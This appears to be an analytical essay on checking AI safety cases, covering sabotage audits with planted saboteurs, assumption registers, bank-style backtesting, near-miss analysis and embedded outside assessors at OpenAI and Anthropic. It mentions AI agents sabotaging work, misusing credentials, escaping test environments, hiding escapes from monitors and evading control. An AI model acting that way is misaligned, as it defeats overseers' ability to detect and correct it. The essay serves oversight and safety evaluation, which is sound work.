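The trial of Anthropic's audit had three saboteurs, so its result alone can't rule out a miss rate of 63%, even for overt sabotage. The transcripts give more reason for confidence, because the researcher found several clear examples of sabotage by each one and did not have to guess.

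These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a new model's faults resemble them, and that the method misses 5% of faults that do and 90% of those that don't. It then misses 47.5% overall, and a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Even if the method never missed a fault of the planted kind, the ratio would rise only to about 2.1. Planting more faults of the same kind would add very little, so the organisers would do better to plant different kinds, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend.

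Developers can also use faults that nobody planted. For example, OpenAI could run any new test for sycophancy on the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, and a good score for that model would show that the test doesn't work. A collection of these faults will contain only those that somebody noticed, so it may leave out the ones that are hardest to detect.

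## Checking assumptions and predictions while a system is in use

A known-answer test covers only the faults its organisers thought of. Once a system is in use, its developer can also check whether the assumptions behind its safety documents still hold and whether the predictions in them come true. To do this, someone must already have written down each assumption or prediction clearly enough that later events could show it to be wrong.

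### Assumptions that can be seen to fail

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations. The paper lists three assumptions for evaluating an existing model: the testers have considered every route to harm, performance on the test tasks is a good measure of performance on dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models depend on seven more, such as that milder warning signs will appear well before a dangerous ability does. Developers would have to justify each assumption to outside experts, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

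Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would probably halt much frontier development at once. Their list is also useful to a developer that carries on. The developer can keep it as an assumption register, which has four entries for each assumption:

- the assumption in plain words
- an observable sign that it has failed
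- a threshold for that sign
- what the developer will withdraw if the sign crosses the threshold

For example, nobody can directly observe that testers have considered every route to harm, but an incident through a route missing from their list would be a clear sign that they hadn't.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, including self-driving vehicles, lists the topics a safety case must address, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. It also requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to keep validating the safety case after release. Software updates, changes in the environment and unforeseen situations can invalidate the safety case.

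A safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on the result. Suppose the claim is that a car detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The indicator could be the number of late detections per million miles. If that number exceeds the threshold, the claim is no longer supported, even if the car has not hit anyone. A measure of how smoothly the car takes corners is not a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

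Each entry also needs someone responsible for it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that the provider of an AI system should supply evidence of the system's abilities and known limitations, and that the organisation using it must show that this evidence applies to its own setting.

### A coding agent inside a company

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its internal code. Its safety case claims that the agent can't do serious damage before somebody notices. A short register, with invented thresholds, might look like this:

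| Assumption | Sign of failure | Threshold | What the company withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only the passwords and keys it was given | The access log shows it using another one | One confirmed case | The agent's access to live systems |
| Reviewers notice harmful changes | They miss harmful changes that a security team has planted | Fewer than 17 of 20 caught in a month | Permission to add code after a single review |
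| The monitor sees what the agent does | Sessions are missing from the monitor's records | More than 1% missing in a day | Permission to run unattended |
| The agent's work resembles the work in its tests | It gets kinds of task that the tests left out | More than 5% of tasks in a week | The tested failure rate, for those tasks |

The alarm threshold for reviewers has to allow for chance. Suppose the alarm goes off when they catch fewer than 17 of 20 harmful changes in a month. If they really catch 95% of harmful changes, this will happen in only about 1.6% of months, or roughly one false alarm every five years. If they grow careless and catch only 70%, the alarm will go off in about 89% of months.

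A sign can also stop working without anyone noticing. If the access log breaks, it will show no misused passwords, just as it would if the agent were well behaved. The security team should occasionally misuse a password itself and check that the log records it.

The company has to fill in the last column before any indicator crosses its threshold. Once one does, the agent may be doing useful work that managers don't want to interrupt, and someone will suggest that the threshold was too strict. At OpenAI, the person who writes the dissenting report would be a good choice to propose the thresholds, because they don't run the project.

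### Backtesting banks' risk models

Backtesting means comparing a method's past predictions with what later happened. Banks backtest value-at-risk models, which estimate how much they could lose on trading. If a 99% one-day model gives a figure of $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't indicate how much more the bank might lose on that day.

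Every day on which the loss exceeds the previous day's figure is an "exception". In 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, sorted the possible counts into three zones. A bank had to hold capital equal to a multiple of its value-at-risk, and the multiple rose with the number of exceptions:

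| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiple | Chance if exceptions really occur on 1% of days | Chance if they occur on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

An accurate model gets a green result with probability 0.892, and a model that is wrong by a factor of two still gets one with probability 0.439. Green is only about twice as likely from the accurate model, so it is weak evidence that the model isn't wrong by that much, though a red result is strong evidence that something is wrong.

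The economist Paul Kupiec published a statistical test for the same purpose in 1995. It measures how much better the observed rate of exceptions explains the data than the promised rate does. For x exceptions in n days and a promised rate p:

K = 2 × ln{ [(x/n)ˣ × (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ] }

If K is above 3.84, the test rejects the model, with about a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate one. For a 99% model and 250 days, the test rejects the model if there are seven or more exceptions, or none at all. A bank with no exceptions may have a model that is too cautious.

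The Swiss bank UBS counted 29 exceptions in 2007, nearly twelve times the expected number. This gives a K of about 92. UBS lost about $18.7 billion that year on investments tied to American home loans.

UBS's value-at-risk model kept producing a figure every day because its only inputs were the bank's positions and past prices. An executive who read the figure in early 2007 would have seen a normal number. The model used five years of price history, which contained no collapse in American housing. UBS also told shareholders in 2008 that it had treated some of its largest mortgage positions as fully hedged, so they added nothing to the value-at-risk, although many of the hedges covered only the first few per cent of losses.

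The exceptions showed that the model was wrong, but not which assumption had failed. They also came late, mostly after the mortgage market broke down that summer, when UBS already owned the positions and could hardly sell them. Even with daily checks, exceptions take time to accumulate. If they start occurring on one day in five, the seventh will come after about 35 trading days. UBS had 50 more exceptions in 2008, so detecting the fault did not quickly lead to an accurate model.

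Kupiec's test also does not account for the size or timing of losses, so 29 exceptions in a few months count the same as 29 spread over a year. Later tests also check for clusters of exceptions, which are a sign that a model adapts too slowly.

### What AI developers have predicted

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. To backtest OpenAI's safety documents against this record, someone would need a prediction from before May of how many such cases to expect, and of what kind. Developers have published a few predictions that events could contradict, but mostly about other things:

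| Document | Prediction | Could a later count contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use | Whether particular kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common | Yes. It got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers for loss of control, based on what a model can do | No. A tier gives no number of incidents |
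| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The model is unreliable on tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Yes, by giving it longer tasks |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | The model is unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Hardly, because the report gives no rate of misbehaviour that would count against this |

OpenAI's simulation is most similar to a bank's model because it gives rates that the company can compare with the rates in later use. But it can't rule out rare events, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

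A weak prediction is also hard to contradict. Suppose OpenAI had predicted only that serious incidents would occur in at most about one in 18,000 tasks, the upper limit supported by its 54,218 simulated coding tasks. If its agents then performed ten million tasks, the prediction would allow for up to about 550 incidents, so either 19 or 500 recorded incidents would be consistent with it.

A useful prediction could be as simple as a developer writing that it expects about five confirmed cases next quarter of an agent using a password it was not given, and that it will withdraw the agents' access to live systems if there are ten or more. If the true average is five cases a quarter, chance alone will produce ten or more in about 3% of quarters. If the true average is 15, the developer will reach the threshold in 93% of quarters. A quarter with no cases would be a reason to check the monitor,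 because the probability of that is less than 1% if the average is five.

Outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents performed. Without that total, they can't calculate a rate from the 19 cases or tell whether a rise in the count comes from worse agents, more agents or better monitoring.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has looked for checkable claims in Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR went on to review several later reports:

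| Date and subject | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence and interviews with staff | Risk is low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low, but several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Some of the non-public evidence | Report does not adequately support its conclusion |
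| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

For the first review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. The checklist is much like an assumption register, except that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the questions but not Anthropic's answers. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

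The same problem came up with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. Anthropic did list the "load-bearing" claims that determine whether its assessment also covers later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. This claim would suit a register well because someone can check it, and the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker if it became false.

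Anthropic privately told METR's reviewers that its experiments on suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than publicly reported. This made the model a little less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the 10% was a random sample of sessions and the agent misbehaved in five sessions, a monitor that caught all misbehavior in the sessions it checked would still have a 59% chance of missing all five.

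In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about automated research overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. By August, the speed-up was close to a threshold Anthropic had mentioned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

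"Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but the estimate was far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A better rule would require action as soon as the developer can no longer show that the indicator is below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

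METR's freedom to publish has grown, with a large exception for non-public information. Anthropic could veto the March review but required only one minor rewording. It could also veto the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing. That review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. For the November work, METR agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, but could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings.

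According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that had several plausible interpretations.

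### Assessors inside OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such access allows deeper study of risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR had already briefly tried such work when it spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

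On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
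| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) bases its assessment on four claims that evidence could refute. One is that a model has never attempted subversion while a company was using it internally, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove. Another is that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. This claim needs tests on cases where the correct answer is already known, because finding no such reasoning could also mean that the monitors don't work.

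The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most to tell from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

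Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

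Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. The Hugging Face break-in involved such a model, so this rule could keep the most important findings from the public. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the pilot, which avoids one of the problems that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

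These assessments have just begun, so it's too early to judge them by their findings. Apollo itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the results.

### Rare catastrophes and near misses

A bank can test a value-at-risk model against 250 results a year, but no one can test a prediction of AI catastrophe by waiting for that many catastrophes. Suppose one expert thinks a system will cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years and another thinks once in ten years. The first expert would give a year without a catastrophe a probability of 99.9% and the second would give it 90%, so such a year favors the first view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. METR was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence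 against frequent disasters, but they can't distinguish between small yearly risks like these.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a related objection to forecasts of AI abilities. Evaluators might earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts, but in 2024 no such records existed, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before a model is dangerous.

Developers can still backtest the steps that lead to a catastrophe. In an invented example, a safety case assumes that an agent will escape from its test environment once a year, that the monitor will miss one escape in ten, and that one missed escape in a hundred will cause a catastrophe. These figures imply one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Over the next year, investigators find ten escapes, three of which the monitor missed. The estimate becomes 10 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03 a year, or one catastrophe in about 33 years. Without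 anyone being seriously hurt, the developer has learned that its original estimate was about 30 times too low.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed near misses in a similar way since 1979. For each event, it estimates the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged if other things had also gone wrong. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission later put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, which it could estimate because engineers had detailed models of the plant's backup systems. AI developers have no comparable model of what an escaped agent would do next.

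Near misses therefore can't replace evidence about the last step. The one-in-a-hundred figure in the example is still a guess, and ten harmless escapes provide little evidence about it if later models have different abilities or aims. Investigators also count only the escapes they find. A model that can hide its escapes would leave fewer near misses on record than one that can't, so the estimated risk would fall even though the actual risk had risen.

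People can also misread near misses as proof of safety. Before the Columbia accident, foam had struck space shuttles on many flights, and each safe landing made NASA's managers less worried about the next strike. A developer can guard against this by deciding in advance that an escape counts against the safety case even if it does no harm.
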